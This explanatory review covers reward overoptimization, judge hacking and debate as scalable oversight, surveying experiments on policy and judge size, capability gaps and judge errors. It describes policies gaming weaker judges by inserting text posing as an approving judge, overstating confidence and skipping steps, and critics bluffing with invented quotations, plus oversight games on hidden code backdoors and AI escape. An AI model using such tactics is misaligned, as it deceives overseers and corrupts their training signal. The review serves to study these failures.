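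The gold rating fell substantially after its peak. In the run with a 4B policy, it dropped from 803 to 501 between steps 320 and 460, while the judge's own rating of the policy rose from 1,808 to 1,972. At those gold ratings, the gold judge should prefer a story from step 320 to one from step 460 about 85% of the time.

With a 4B answer-only judge, larger policies simply did better. The 8B policy reached its peak of 1,736 points at step 450, close to the end of the run, and no other combination of policy and judge scored higher. The gap between the two kinds of judge also grew with the policy:

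| Policy size | Lead of the answer-only judge's policy at its peak (Elo) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 8B | 302 | 158 to 573 |

The choice of judge thus had little effect on the smallest policy but a large effect on the largest. This fits the idea that a more capable policy amplifies whatever its judge rewards, good or bad. However, the intervals are wide and reflect only the uncertainty in the gold judge's comparisons. Each combination had a single training run, so the variation between random seeds is unknown. Raychev and colleagues say that larger policies may exploit a judge's weaknesses sooner, but that their data do not identify the mechanism.

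### Larger judges for the same policy

The same experiment also varied the judge while keeping the policy at 4B. Larger answer-only judges produced better policies, even when the judge was already larger than the policy. The five best checkpoints of each run had an average gold rating of 1,467 with a 4B judge, 1,513 with an 8B judge and 1,630 with a 14B judge. Larger reasoning judges also tended to produce better policies, but less consistently, and the 8B judge (1,488) did slightly better than the 14B one (1,437). Using a judge the same size as the policy is therefore not enough to get the most out of training, at least with answer-only judges.

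Raychev and colleagues summarized the results with a formula that adds a fixed number of Elo points each time the policy or the judge doubles in size:

| Kind of judge | Doubling the policy | Doubling the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-only | +176 | +136 |
| Reasoning | +119 | +116 |

A gain of 136 points corresponds to winning about 69% of comparisons. These figures describe 16 combinations of policy, judge size and kind of judge, and are not forecasts of the effect of another doubling. They are also measured at the best checkpoints, so a policy that peaks early and then collapses counts as a success.

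The experiments omit the combinations of policy and judge size that would be most informative about a capability gap. Every run included either a 4B policy or a 4B judge, so no run paired an 8B policy with a 14B judge or a 0.6B policy with a 0.6B judge. The formula also has no term for the interaction between policy size and judge size, so it can't show whether a larger policy needs a larger judge more than a smaller policy does.

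A comparison closer to that question is between an 8B policy with a 4B judge and a 4B policy with an 8B judge, which have the same total size. The 8B policy scored higher than the 4B policy with answer-only judges (1,645 points against 1,513) but lower with reasoning judges (1,402 against 1,488).

All these ratings rely on the gold judge, and there are reasons to doubt it. It agreed with Reddit votes on 79% of held-out pairs, but people wrote those stories, and policies under heavy optimization write differently. In the run with a 4B policy and a 4B answer-only judge, the gold judge rated the best checkpoint highly even though 94% of that checkpoint's stories shared the same opening line.

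The gold judge is an answer-only model from the same family as the other judges, which were trained on its labels. It may share errors with the smaller answer-only judges that it doesn't share with the reasoning judges. If so, it would give high scores to a policy that exploited those errors, and the answer-only runs would appear safer than they are. Raychev and colleagues raise a version of this possibility but don't resolve it.

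A small check gives some support to the suspicion. A different Qwen3 model, with 235 billion parameters, compared stories from policies trained with answer-only judges and policies trained with reasoning judges. Based on the gold ratings, the answer-only policies should have won about 69% of comparisons when the training judges were 4B and about 82% when they were 14B. They won 17 of 40 (43%) and 25 of 40 (63%). The samples are small and the second judge used different instructions, but it clearly favored the answer-only policies less than the gold judge did. The finding that larger policies do better with answer-only judges depends on the same gold ratings.

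### What each experiment held fixed

| Experiment | Scorer as the policy grows | Basis of comparison | Larger or more capable policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Same reward model | KL | Same peak and gap, smaller gain |
| Mahmoud and colleagues | Same weak judge | Training steps | Same rise in false credits, higher gold reward |
| Direct alignment | Grows with the policy | Same β | Less overoptimization |
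| Simulated environments | Same hand-written reward | Trained agents | Often lower true reward |
| Raychev and colleagues, reasoning judge | Same 4B judge | Training steps | Higher peak, earlier decline |
| Raychev and colleagues, answer-only judge | Same 4B judge | Training steps | Higher gold rating |

The early peaks are measured in training steps and Gao and colleagues' result in KL, but this difference doesn't reconcile them. It could if larger policies moved further at each step, because they could then peak in fewer steps at the same KL. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, however, the larger policy moved less at each step and peaked at nearly the same KL, so it must have taken more steps to peak. The two results therefore disagree more when both are measured in steps.

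The 8B policy in the newer experiment must therefore have moved faster than the smaller policies, peaked at a lower KL, or both. The surviving KL records don't show which, because the experimenters smoothed some of them and no longer know exactly how they processed the rest. Larger policies also don't always peak after fewer steps. In Mahmoud and colleagues' runs, the panel's score peaked at step 250 for the 7B policy, step 200 for the 14B and step 400, the last checkpoint, for the 32B.

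Larger policies also start out better, which leaves them less room to improve. Once a larger policy has made the real improvements it can, only the judge's errors can raise its reward further, so it could peak early without being any better at finding those errors. This probably doesn't explain why the 8B policy peaked at step 130. With an answer-only judge, the same policy kept improving until step 450, so it still had plenty of room to improve if the gold ratings are right. The reasoning judge's errors are a more likely cause, even though the reasoning judges were more accurate than the answer-only ones on human-written stories.

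The type of reward may matter most. The proxy in the traffic task had one large flaw, and an agent needed some skill to exploit it. A learned reward model has many small errors, and even a weak policy writes some overrated answers by chance. In the Bayesian account, training makes those answers more common by a factor that doesn't depend on the policy's size. But an answer that the starting policy almost never writes stays rare even after its probability is multiplied by a large factor, and in practice it may never be sampled during training.

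On this view, policy size should matter little for crude errors, such as a preference for long answers, and much more for errors that take skill to exploit, such as accepting a subtly wrong proof that the judge can't follow. The GPT-3 policies that Gao and colleagues used in 2022 may have been too weak, at every size they tried, to exploit errors that take skill. None of these experiments sorted errors by the skill needed to exploit them, so this remains a conjecture.

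## What happens when the judge is weaker than the policy, and can debate help?

A policy trained against a weaker judge can learn to convince the judge instead of solving the task. Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind observed this on math problems whose final answers they could check. Adding a critic that argues against each solution largely prevented the decline in accuracy, although the critic also learned to exploit the judge.

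The policy was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and the judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, with its weights frozen. The judge saw each problem and solution but never the reference answer. The policy soon passed the judge's own score of about 66% on the problems, so for most of the run the judge was grading a model better at the task than itself.

### Training against the judge alone

In the baseline runs, the judge's votes were the only reward. The reward rose throughout training. The policy's accuracy on held-out problems also rose at first, but it peaked early and then fell. Meanwhile the judge became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Kenton and colleagues track this with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

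MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

TP and FP are the numbers of right and wrong answers that the judge accepts, and TN and FN are the numbers of wrong and right answers that it rejects. The coefficient is 1 for a perfect judge, 0 for one whose verdicts have no relation to the truth, and −1 for one that is always wrong. An invented example shows why it is more useful here than the judge's plain accuracy. Suppose the policy gets 70 of 100 problems right both early and late in training:

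| | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 63 of 70 | 69 of 70 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 9 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| Reward (share accepted) | 72% | 96% |
| Judge's accuracy | 84% | 72% |
| MCC | 0.61 | 0.20 |

The late judge accepts nearly everything. Its accuracy is still 72% because most of the answers are right, but the MCC has fallen by two-thirds.

In the actual runs, the policy learned to add text to its solutions that posed as the judge or an opponent approving the work. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of solutions contained such text, and by 60%, almost all did. The policy also stated its answers very confidently, skipped steps, and sometimes declared that a problem was flawed. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and increasingly just repeated the policy's steps. Since the judge's weights never changed, changes in the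 solutions must have led it to check less.

In one problem, a boss puts letters 1 to 9 on top of a secretary's pile during the day, and the secretary types whichever letter is on top. Letter 8 has been typed by lunch, and the task is to count the possible orders for typing the remaining letters. The policy answered 128, the number of ways to choose which of letters 1 to 7 are still in the pile, because it assumed that letter 9 always comes next. The correct answer is 704, since letter 9 may have been typed before lunch or may arrive after some of the others are typed. The policy also wrote that "Bob can't find flaws" (Bob is the critic in the debate version) and several times mentioned being rewarded. The judge repeated the mistaken assumption and accepted the answer.

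The prompt may have encouraged this by stating that the policy had to convince a judge, possibly one less capable than itself, to be rewarded. A policy without that hint might have taken longer to start addressing the judge.

These tricks also seem to carry over easily to new problems. The reward was much higher on training problems than on held-out ones when it came from an answer checker, but the gap was much smaller when it came from the judge. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge's errors are similar from question to question, while mathematical skills are more specific. If so, a policy could learn a habit from a few exploitable problems and then use it everywhere.

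Two simpler remedies made things worse. Asking the judge to choose the better of two solutions sped up reward hacking, because the judge preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness. Making the policy write short numbered steps, which should be easier to check, lowered its peak accuracy and made accuracy decline faster.

### How the debate works

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves. A judge who would never find a flaw alone may recognize it once someone points it out. For this to work, models must become better at refuting arguments as they become better at making them, as *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) states.

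In Kenton and colleagues' version, one model plays both sides:

1. As the solver, the policy reasons privately and then writes a solution.
2. As the critic, it reads the solution, without the solver's private reasoning, and writes a short critique.
3. In a longer version, the solver then writes a rebuttal.
4. The judge reads the exchange and votes eight times on whether the original final answer is right.
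5. The solver's reward is the share of votes in its favor, r, and the critic's reward is 1 − r.

If six of the eight votes favor the solution, the solver earns 0.75 and the critic 0.25. To train a turn, the experimenters sample several versions of it after the same opening and continue the debate from each one to a verdict. They then compare the rewards to see which version worked best. After training, they discard the critic and keep only the solver's first answer, so the critic matters only through its effect on the solver.

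The critic's reward never depends on the truth. One version of its prompt instructed it to be honest and to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. By the end it rarely conceded that a solution was correct, and it behaved like a critic instructed to argue against every solution. The method therefore relies on the judge finding real flaws more convincing than invented ones.

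In one algebra problem, the solver derived a lower bound for a quantity and assumed the quantity could reach it. The critic pointed out in a few sentences that it could not, because the relevant cubic equation would then have only one real root and the problem required three. The judge worked through the algebra and rejected the solution. In another problem, the critic wrongly claimed that a correct solution mishandled a special case, and the judge checked the objection and dismissed it.

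### What debate gained

The best accuracy on held-out problems was 74.7% with debate and 72.6% with the judge alone. A policy that trained directly on the reference answers reached 77.3%, which serves as a ceiling. Debate therefore recovered a little under half of the difference:

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) = 2.1 / 4.7 ≈ 45%

This percentage is less certain than the direction of the result. The baseline figure pools three runs and the debate figure pools four, but the ceiling comes from only one. If the ceiling had been a point higher, the share recovered would be 37%, and if it had been a point lower, 57%. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

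Debate's two-point gain in peak accuracy is small, but debate also kept accuracy stable, which matters more in practice. The experimenters used reference answers to find each run's peak. A developer who needs a judge usually has no such answers and sees only the reward. In the baseline, the reward keeps rising even as accuracy peaks and then declines, so the developer can't tell when to stop training. With debate, accuracy leveled off about 40% of the way through training and stayed near its peak, so a developer who trained for too long would have lost little. Kenton and colleagues also consider this stability more important than the higher peak.

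Debate needs more training steps to reach its peak, partly because only half of each batch trains the solver. Kenton and colleagues don't know why accuracy stays below the ceiling, or exactly why the judge's performance doesn't decline. They tested only problems with a definite final answer, and persuasive wrong answers may be harder to expose on tasks without one.

### Weakening the judge further

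The researchers then weakened the same judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its written verdict to fewer than 50 words. It could now rarely solve the problems itself. This widened the capability gap but also made the judge worse in absolute terms, and Wang later tried to separate those two effects.

Without a critique, the policy hacked the weakened judge faster than the standard one. A critique slowed the decline, and a critique followed by a rebuttal slowed it more. The three setups ranked in the same order on the policy's accuracy and the judge's MCC. With the critique and rebuttal, the policy came close to the accuracy it had reached with the standard judge and only a critique. A rebuttal had not helped the standard judge, apparently because a single critique was enough to keep its performance steady.

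A longer debate can therefore make up for part of a judge's weakness. The weakened judge with a rebuttal started from a lower MCC than the standard judge with a critique, but its MCC declined at a similar rate. Kenton and colleagues infer that the rate of decline may matter more for the policy's final accuracy than the judge's starting MCC, although a lower starting MCC slows learning.

The debates themselves were less encouraging, because the critic mostly bluffed against the weakened judge. It invented quotations from the solution, claimed that the solver had misread the problem, and emphasized its claims with bold text and capital letters. The solver's rebuttals used similar tactics. The critique alone easily swayed the judge, but when the judge also saw a rebuttal, it focused more on the mathematics.

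### When the critic fools the judge

In preliminary experiments with the standard judge and no length limit, the critic exploited the judge's bias toward length by writing long critiques, and the policy's accuracy collapsed. Limits of 50, 100 or 150 words prevented this. Even with a limit, the critic made many superficial objections, such as asking whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. Kenton and colleagues regard judge hacking as the default outcome of debate training with current models unless something restrains the players.

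A word limit also restricts honest criticism. A critic can point out an arithmetic mistake in one sentence, but explaining a subtle error in a long proof may take far more than 100 words. Subtle errors are also the ones a weaker judge is least likely to find without help.

A further experiment suggests that the critic struggles more to persuade the judge than to spot errors. The researchers froze the solver and trained only the critic, this time using the reference answers. The critic learned to classify solutions as right or wrong reasonably well when rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. The judge may have been too unlikely to change its initial assessment, or its votes may have been too noisy for the critic to learn from.

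Another group, working at about the same time, saw critics fool the judge even while the policy improved. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model with 30 billion parameters, on competition mathematics, with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B as the judge. One version of their debate had four turns: a solution, a critique, a rebuttal and a final reply from the critic. After the first 50 training steps, the judge's accuracy fell sharply, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to call the solution correct in its first turn and wrong in its last, when the solver could no longer respond.

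The policy's accuracy nevertheless kept rising, and ended above that of a policy trained with the judge alone but below that of one trained on reference answers. Training in this experiment, as in GRPO, depended only on relative rewards within each problem. If a critic lowers every solution's reward by a similar amount, better solutions can still receive higher rewards than worse ones. The proxy–gold gap then becomes negative. For example, if 80% of solutions are right and the judge rejects half of those and all the wrong ones, the judge's score is 40%, which is 40 points below the true accuracy.

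This result comes from a single random seed. The policy trained with the judge alone also improved throughout, so the experiment can't show whether debate prevents the kind of collapse that Kenton and colleagues saw.

The researchers attribute the critic's behavior to two features of their debates. The critic earns reward for a rejection whether or not the solution is right, and it speaks last. But Kenton and colleagues' two-turn debate has both features too, and its judge performed well. Length is a more likely reason for the difference, since the critics in the Qwen experiment could write up to 768 tokens, or several hundred words, per turn. The judge in that experiment was probably weaker as well, and Kenton and colleagues' critics also started bluffing once the judge was weak enough. Nobody has yet varied these factors one at a time.

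### Does the critic need training?

Debate as originally proposed trains both sides against each other, but an untrained critic may provide most of the benefit. Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate, tested this with best-of-n sampling instead of reinforcement learning. For each question, the group sampled 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, and a judge scored every combination. The group could then simulate a stronger solver or critic by picking the best from more of the samples, without training anything.

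The debaters were mainly Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the judges were weaker open models that gave a verdict in a single token. The 28 questions covered programming, visual puzzles and formal proofs in Lean. With no critic, selecting harder for the judge's approval lowered accuracy on the programming questions but raised it by about 20 percentage points on the puzzles. Adding a critic reduced judge hacking on the programming and Lean questions. But selecting the most damaging critiques made essentially no difference to the solver's accuracy on any of the three tasks.

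A rebuttal helped on programming and the puzzles but hurt on Lean. A control experiment gave the solver an equivalent amount of extra thinking instead of a debate, to check whether debate helped only because it used more text. Debate did better on programming and the puzzles, but extra thinking did better on Lean.

Kenton and colleagues concluded instead that the critic has to train alongside the solver, because debates with a frozen critic did no better than the judge alone in their preliminary experiments. The difference between best-of-n and reinforcement learning may explain the disagreement. Best-of-n handles each question separately, so the solver can't learn a trick on one question and reuse it on the next. Reinforcement learning allows this reuse, and over a long run a solver might learn to defeat a frozen critic as well as a frozen judge. Arcadia Alignment acknowledge this limitation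 of best-of-n, and that they had too few samples to detect a small benefit from a better critic.

### How weak can the judge be?

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal found in *When does debate help a weak judge?* that on code and logic problems, debate improved on the baselines only when the judge was above a threshold of capability. The pairs above the threshold included Claude Opus 4.6 judged by Opus 4.5, and Gemini 3.1 Pro judged by Gemini 3 Flash. In these pairs, the judge is weaker than the debaters but still very capable. This makes debate more useful to developers who use one generation of model to judge the next, as Kenton and colleagues expect, than to people who must judge systems far more capable than themselves.

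*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) compares debate with showing the judge only the answer and with consultancy, in which a single model argues its case unopposed. It also describes earlier work that measured how well a weaker overseer supervises a stronger system in four games, including debate. For a given difference in Elo rating between overseer and system, debate had the highest success rate, but success fell in all four games as the system became stronger.

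## Is it the capability gap that matters, or the judge's own errors?

When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge, the policy hacked it faster. A weaker judge is further behind the policy in capability and also makes more errors, so either the wider gap or the extra errors could explain this result.

If the capability gap causes overoptimization, any judge will eventually fail as policies improve, so developers have to keep improving their judges at the same pace. If the judge's errors cause it, an accurate judge can remain useful for stronger policies, and an inaccurate one is unsafe even for a policy much weaker than itself.

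### Why varying the judge is not enough

Suppose that the capabilities of the judge, j, and the policy, p, are on the same scale, and that the severity of hacking is roughly:

severity = c − a × j + b × p

On the gap account, only the difference j − p matters, so b equals a. On the judge account, the policy's capability doesn't matter, so b is zero. An experiment that varies only the judge can't distinguish the two, because it measures only a, which should be positive on both accounts.

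Comparing b with a requires a crossed design, in which several policies each train against several judges. The results form a grid with a row for each judge and a column for each policy, both in order of capability and evenly spaced. The gap account predicts equally severe hacking along each diagonal, where the gap is constant, while the judge account predicts it along each row. Raychev and colleagues' experiments fill only one row and one column of this grid.

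### Oversight as a difference in ratings

The four oversight games mentioned in the previous section come from Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, who put the gap account in quantitative form. They treat oversight as a contest between an overseer, the Guard, and a system that tries to get past it, the Houdini. Models played each other in both roles, and each received a separate Elo rating for each role. The Guard's chance of winning depends only on the difference between the two ratings:

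P(Guard wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((Houdini's rating − Guard's rating) / 400))

A Guard that is 200 points behind, for example, wins 24% of the time.

These ratings measure skill at one game. To measure general capability, the researchers used ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on models' answers. They assumed that skill at a game stays flat until a model is capable enough to play, then rises in a straight line and levels off once the model has mastered the game.

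In Mafia, five villagers try to identify a hidden killer. In debate, a judge decides which of two debaters is right. In Backdoor Code, the Houdini hides a malicious flaw in a program and the Guard inspects the code. In Wargames, an AI tries to escape from a fictional company while a monitor tries to stop it. An overseer 400 points behind in general capability has an estimated success rate of 51.7% in debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. The debate figure is close to the 50% a judge would get by guessing.

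These percentages are extrapolations, because the 14 models' Chatbot Arena ratings range from 1,103 to 1,377, so no two models were 400 points apart. The estimates also assume a chain of oversight, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then checks the next. The chain is assumed to have the number of links that gives the best overall chance of success.

The gap in general capability determines the result only if it improves both roles at the same rate. Let g be a model's general rating and m the number of points of game skill it gains per point of general rating. Away from the flat parts of the curves:

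Houdini's rating − Guard's rating = constant + m(Houdini) × g(Houdini) − m(Guard) × g(Guard)

The outcome depends only on the difference in general ratings if the two slopes are equal, but Engels and colleagues found that they were not. In debate and Wargames, more capable models were better Guards but hardly better Houdinis, so the outcome depended mainly on the overseer's own capability, as the judge account predicts. In Backdoor Code, general capability helped the Houdini much more than the Guard. Even there, stronger models produced working backdoors more often but did not hide them better.

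The models played from prompts, without training against their overseers. A Houdini therefore could not learn a Guard's weaknesses over thousands of attempts, as a policy can during reinforcement learning. Engels and colleagues leave that case to future work.

### Twelve pairings of policy and judge

Wang ran a crossed experiment with training. The policies were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. They first learned to imitate 2,000 solutions to grade-school word problems, then trained with GRPO on 5,473 other problems for 150 to 250 steps, with no KL penalty. The judge received the problem and the solution but not the reference answer, and it output a verdict without writing out any reasoning.

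Three Qwen2.5 judges (1.5B, 3B and 7B) and a 3B Llama judge scored both the 0.5B and 1.5B policies. An 8B Llama judge and two OLMo 2 judges (1B and 7B) scored only the 0.5B policy, and a 0.6B Qwen3 judge scored only the 1.5B policy. This makes 12 pairings of judge and policy, with two to four training runs each.

Before training, Wang used the AUC (area under the curve) to measure how well each judge distinguished the policy's right answers from its wrong ones. The AUC is the probability that the judge scores a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect judge gets 1. Wang also set a cutoff for each pairing so that the judge initially accepted 80% of right answers.

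Wang measures how fast and how far the policy hacks the judge using the fooled fraction, which is the rise in the false-positive rate as a share of the largest possible rise. The onset, which measures speed, is the first training step at which the fooled fraction reaches 0.5 and stays there for two consecutive five-step windows. The plateau, which measures extent, is the average fooled fraction over steps 101 to 150. Wang also reports the onset for a threshold of 0.3, because the Qwen 7B judge's plateau is just below 0.5.

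### A worked pair

Before running the 3B judge, Wang chose two pairs of pairings to compare. In each pair, the judge with the larger lead over its policy is also the less accurate judge, so the two accounts make different predictions. The lead is the difference in log-odds:

judge's lead = ln[AUC / (1 − AUC)] − ln[accuracy / (1 − accuracy)]

Here, a policy's accuracy is the share of problems it solves before training. This scale is somewhat arbitrary, since even a judge that guesses would lead a policy that solves 33% of the problems. Only comparisons between leads are meaningful. Ranking by number of parameters gives the same order in both pairs.

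| | 0.5B policy, 3B judge | 1.5B policy, 7B judge |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's size relative to policy | 6.3 times | 4.9 times |
| Policy's initial accuracy | 33% | 61% |
| Judge's initial AUC | 0.844 | 0.873 |
| Judge's lead | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| Wrong answers accepted, before training | 26.5% | 21.8% |
| Wrong answers accepted, steps 101–150 | 86% | 54% |
| Onset | Step 26 | Step 90 |
| Plateau | 0.82 | 0.41 |

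The 3B judge's false-positive rate rose by 59.5 percentage points out of a possible 73.5, a fooled fraction of about 0.81 (Wang's figure of 0.82 uses unrounded rates). The 7B judge's rate rose by about 32 points out of a possible 78, a fooled fraction of 0.41.

The 0.5B policy fooled the 3B judge 3.5 times sooner than the 1.5B policy fooled the 7B judge. If the capability gap determined the onset, the 3B judge should have lasted at least as long, because it had the larger lead over its policy. All four runs with the 3B judge reached the onset by step 34, while the earliest of the four with the 7B judge reached it at step 51. The 0.5B policy also reached a fooled fraction of 0.3 at a lower KL divergence from its starting point, 5 to 7 nats compared with 14 to 16 nats for the 1.5B policy in the two runs with suitable records. A policy that moves further at each step therefore doesn't fully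 explain the difference in onset.

The other pair gave a similar result. The 1.5B judge had a larger lead over the 0.5B policy than the 3B judge had over the 1.5B policy (1.8 against 1.0). The 0.5B policy fooled its judge 1.9 times sooner than the 1.5B policy did, and the plateau was 0.32 higher.

### The same judge with two policies

Both the policy and the judge differ within each of these pairs, so the policy could explain some of the difference. The four judges that scored both policies allow a more direct test of b. The judge's lead is smaller over the 1.5B policy than over the 0.5B policy, so the gap account predicts an earlier onset and a higher plateau for the 1.5B policy in every row.

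| Judge | Judge's lead, 0.5B / 1.5B policy | Onset at 0.3 (steps) | Plateau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.8 / 0.3 | 14 / 17 | 0.98 / 0.97 |
| Llama 3B | 1.9 / 0.4 | 19 / 34 | 0.83 / 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 2.4 / 1.0 | 17 / 23 | 0.82 / 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2.7 / 1.5 | 49 / 45 | 0.37 / 0.41 |

For three of the four judges, overoptimization began later with the more capable policy. With the 7B judge, the small difference in onset is within the noise, and the difference in plateau disappears after correcting for right answers that the answer checker misread. The larger policy reached the higher threshold of 0.5 sooner with this judge (around step 90, versus step 192 for the smaller policy), but three of the four runs with the smaller policy ended without reaching it, so this estimate is uncertain.

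The more capable policy's wrong answers also come from harder problems, which could distort the comparison. Wang therefore looked separately at 324 problems that both policies had got wrong in every initial sample. Late in training, the fooled fraction on these problems was 0.98 for both policies with the Qwen 1.5B judge. For the smaller and larger policy respectively, it was 0.83 and 0.66 with the 3B judge, and 0.37 and 0.34 with the 7B judge. The more capable policy showed no sign of being better at fooling its judge on these problems.

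### What predicts speed and depth

Wang also calculated rank correlations across all 12 pairings between the initial measurements and the hacking that followed, with 95% intervals:

| Measured before training | Correlation with plateau | Correlation with onset at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's AUC | −0.69 (−0.94 to −0.14) | 0.51 (−0.18 to 0.92) |
| Judge's lead over the policy | −0.30 (−0.80 to 0.34) | 0.15 (−0.52 to 0.72) |

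Policies fooled judges less deeply when the judges had a higher AUC, and only this correlation, of the four, has an interval that excludes zero. But the experiment does not show that AUC predicts the plateau better than the lead does. The difference between their correlations is −0.38, with an interval from −0.95 to 0.00. The true uncertainty is larger because the calculation treats the pairings as independent, even though they share policies and judges.

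More runs of the same pairings would not help much in separating AUC from the lead. The lead is the log-odds of the AUC minus a constant for each policy, so the judges' ranking is the same by either measure within the seven pairings with the 0.5B policy and within the five with the 1.5B policy. Only the comparison between policies can separate the two measures, and there are just two policies.

AUC also leaves much of the difference in plateaus unexplained. Against the 0.5B policy, the plateau was 0.37 for the Qwen 7B judge, 0.67 for the Llama 8B judge and 0.85 for the OLMo 7B judge. Their AUCs were much closer together, at 0.885, 0.842 and 0.829. The Qwen 3B judge's AUC of 0.844 was almost the same as the Llama 8B judge's, but its plateau was 0.82.

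Judges may also favor answers from their own model family. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan et al., 2025) found that models better at solving problems are more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or from their own family. All of Wang's policies are Qwen2.5 models, so this bias should have made the Qwen2.5 judges easier to fool. The Qwen2.5 7B judge was still the hardest to fool, so the bias doesn't explain its advantage over the Llama and OLMo judges.

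### Did the policies learn any mathematics?

The judges' rewards did not clearly improve the policies at any point. No pairing raised average accuracy on 200 held-out problems by more than 4 percentage points, and with the OLMo 1B judge, accuracy fell from 33% to 2%. Accuracy on the answers sampled during training rose in 11 of the 12 pairings. In the four of these that Wang checked, this was mostly because the policies more often sampled the answers that were already most likely.

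To see whether the training recipe was at fault, Wang repeated it with an answer checker supplying the reward. After 150 steps, the 1.5B policy had gained 5.4 points on 500 held-out problems (interval 1.3 to 9.6), and the 0.5B policy had gained 2.2 (interval −1.5 to 5.9). The judges' errors therefore prevented an improvement that the recipe could produce in the larger policy. The smaller policy might not have improved much in so few steps under any reward.

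This limits the comparison with Gao and colleagues' experiment, in which quality first rose and then fell. Wang measures how quickly a policy learns to exploit errors the judge makes from the start. In a longer run, where the policy also learns to solve problems, its capability might matter more.

### The missing case of a weaker judge

The worry about capability gaps is mainly about judges less capable than their policies, and Wang's experiment hardly covers this case. The only judge smaller than its policy, Qwen3 0.6B, solves the problems about as well as the 1.5B policy. Wang compared it with the Qwen2.5 1.5B judge, which had a slightly lower AUC on the same policy's answers (0.677 against 0.702).

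The smaller judge reached a fooled fraction of 0.3 at step 18 and the larger one at step 17. Their fooled fractions plateaued at 0.98 and 0.97, so the smaller judge had almost no room to do worse. This gives no evidence of an effect of the capability gap, but Wang said before the runs that this pairing could not distinguish between the accounts. The smaller judge also comes from a different model family and uses a different prompt format.

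The experiment also covers only one kind of problem and policies of at most 1.5 billion parameters, which may be too weak to show an effect of the capability gap that appears only in more capable policies.

Mahmoud and colleagues' larger policies, with up to 32 billion parameters, exploited the same weak judge about as much as the smaller ones, which fits the view that the judge's own errors are what matter. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) shows that severe hacking can occur without a capability gap. Zhou trained Qwen3 models against their own judgments, with their reasoning suppressed. The share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94% while accuracy stayed at 20%, so by the end it must have accepted more than 92% of the wrong answers.

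### Whose errors are they?

A judge's error rate also depends on which model wrote the answers. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models as both solvers and judges, without training any of them. On mathematics, Qwen2.5 72B as a judge rejected 68% of the wrong answers written by Llama 3.1 8B, but only 17% of those written by the stronger Qwen3 32B. Nearly all the judges showed the same pattern. Wrong solutions from stronger models were more often internally consistent and had fewer obvious mistakes, such as contradictions.

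The same effect appears in Wang's data. All four judges that scored both policies had a lower AUC on the larger policy's answers. For the Qwen 1.5B judge, it fell from 0.740 to 0.677. The AUC therefore depends on the policy as well as the judge, and a more capable policy could worsen hacking by making the judge less accurate. The larger policy didn't worsen hacking in these runs, perhaps because it earned more of its reward from right answers. Lyu and colleagues likewise conclude that the risk from a loophole depends on both the policy and the judge.

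An overall error rate also doesn't identify which errors a policy can exploit. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and Dekoninck (2026) built systematic errors into the rewards for arithmetic tasks. Consistently rejecting certain right answers had much the same effect as random noise, but accepting certain wrong ones consistently could make training level off early or collapse, depending on the pattern of errors rather than their overall rate. This may be why Wang's judges with similar AUCs had such different plateaus.

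Measuring a judge once, before training, also doesn't reliably show whether training will help. According to the theory in *Rate or Fate?* (2026), training improves a policy if the judge accepts a larger share of right answers than of wrong ones, and otherwise stalls or makes the policy worse. At Wang's cutoffs, every judge initially met this condition, and the two shares differed by about 0.25 to 0.64. But accuracy fell in most of the pairings, as the policies began to write more of the wrong answers that their judges accept.

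### An experiment that could separate the accounts

A decisive experiment would need at least four policies and four judges from the same model family, with every policy trained against every judge. Some judges should be clearly worse than some policies at solving the problems, not just smaller. Several pairings would then have the same capability gap but different judges, both where the policy is more capable and where the judge is. Adding judges from a second family would show how much the result depends on the policy and judge being from the same family.

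The task should be one on which every policy improves when an answer checker supplies the reward. Otherwise, when a policy fails to improve under a judge, the experiment can't show whether it hacked the judge instead of learning or could not have learned the task anyway. The experimenters should also test every judge on both a common set of wrong answers and each policy's own wrong answers. The common set would measure the judge's accuracy independently of the policy, and the difference between the two results would show how much harder a more capable policy's errors are to catch.

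*Verification Mirage* (2026) analyzes 122,364 judgments of wrong answers to medical questions about images. It estimates separate effects for the judge, for the model that wrote the answer, and for cases where the two are the same model. A similar analysis of training runs could estimate a and b separately, along with any interaction between them. An interaction would matter if policy capability made no difference until the policy was well ahead of its judge.

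Even a full grid would not separate a judge's capability from its errors, because weaker judges usually make more of them. With the method Egashira and colleagues used, experimenters could separate the two by making an answer checker accept a fixed set of wrong answers and training policies of increasing capability against it. Only the policy would then change. If more capable policies still exploited the errors sooner or more often, b would be positive for reasons other than the judge's accuracy.

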